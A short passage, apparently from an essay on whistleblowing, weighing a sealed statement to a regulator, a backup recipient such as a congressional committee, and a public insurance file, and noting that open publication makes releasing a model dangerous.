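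If the regulator lacks the skill or the will to act, it may do nothing with the statement. The reporter can reduce this risk by naming a second recipient, such as a congressional committee, and telling the lawyer to send it the file if the regulator has not acted after three months. A public insurance file doesn't depend on a capable official, because any reader can look for the scandal in it. That is an advantage if the file contains only memos, but the same open access makes publishing a model dangerous.
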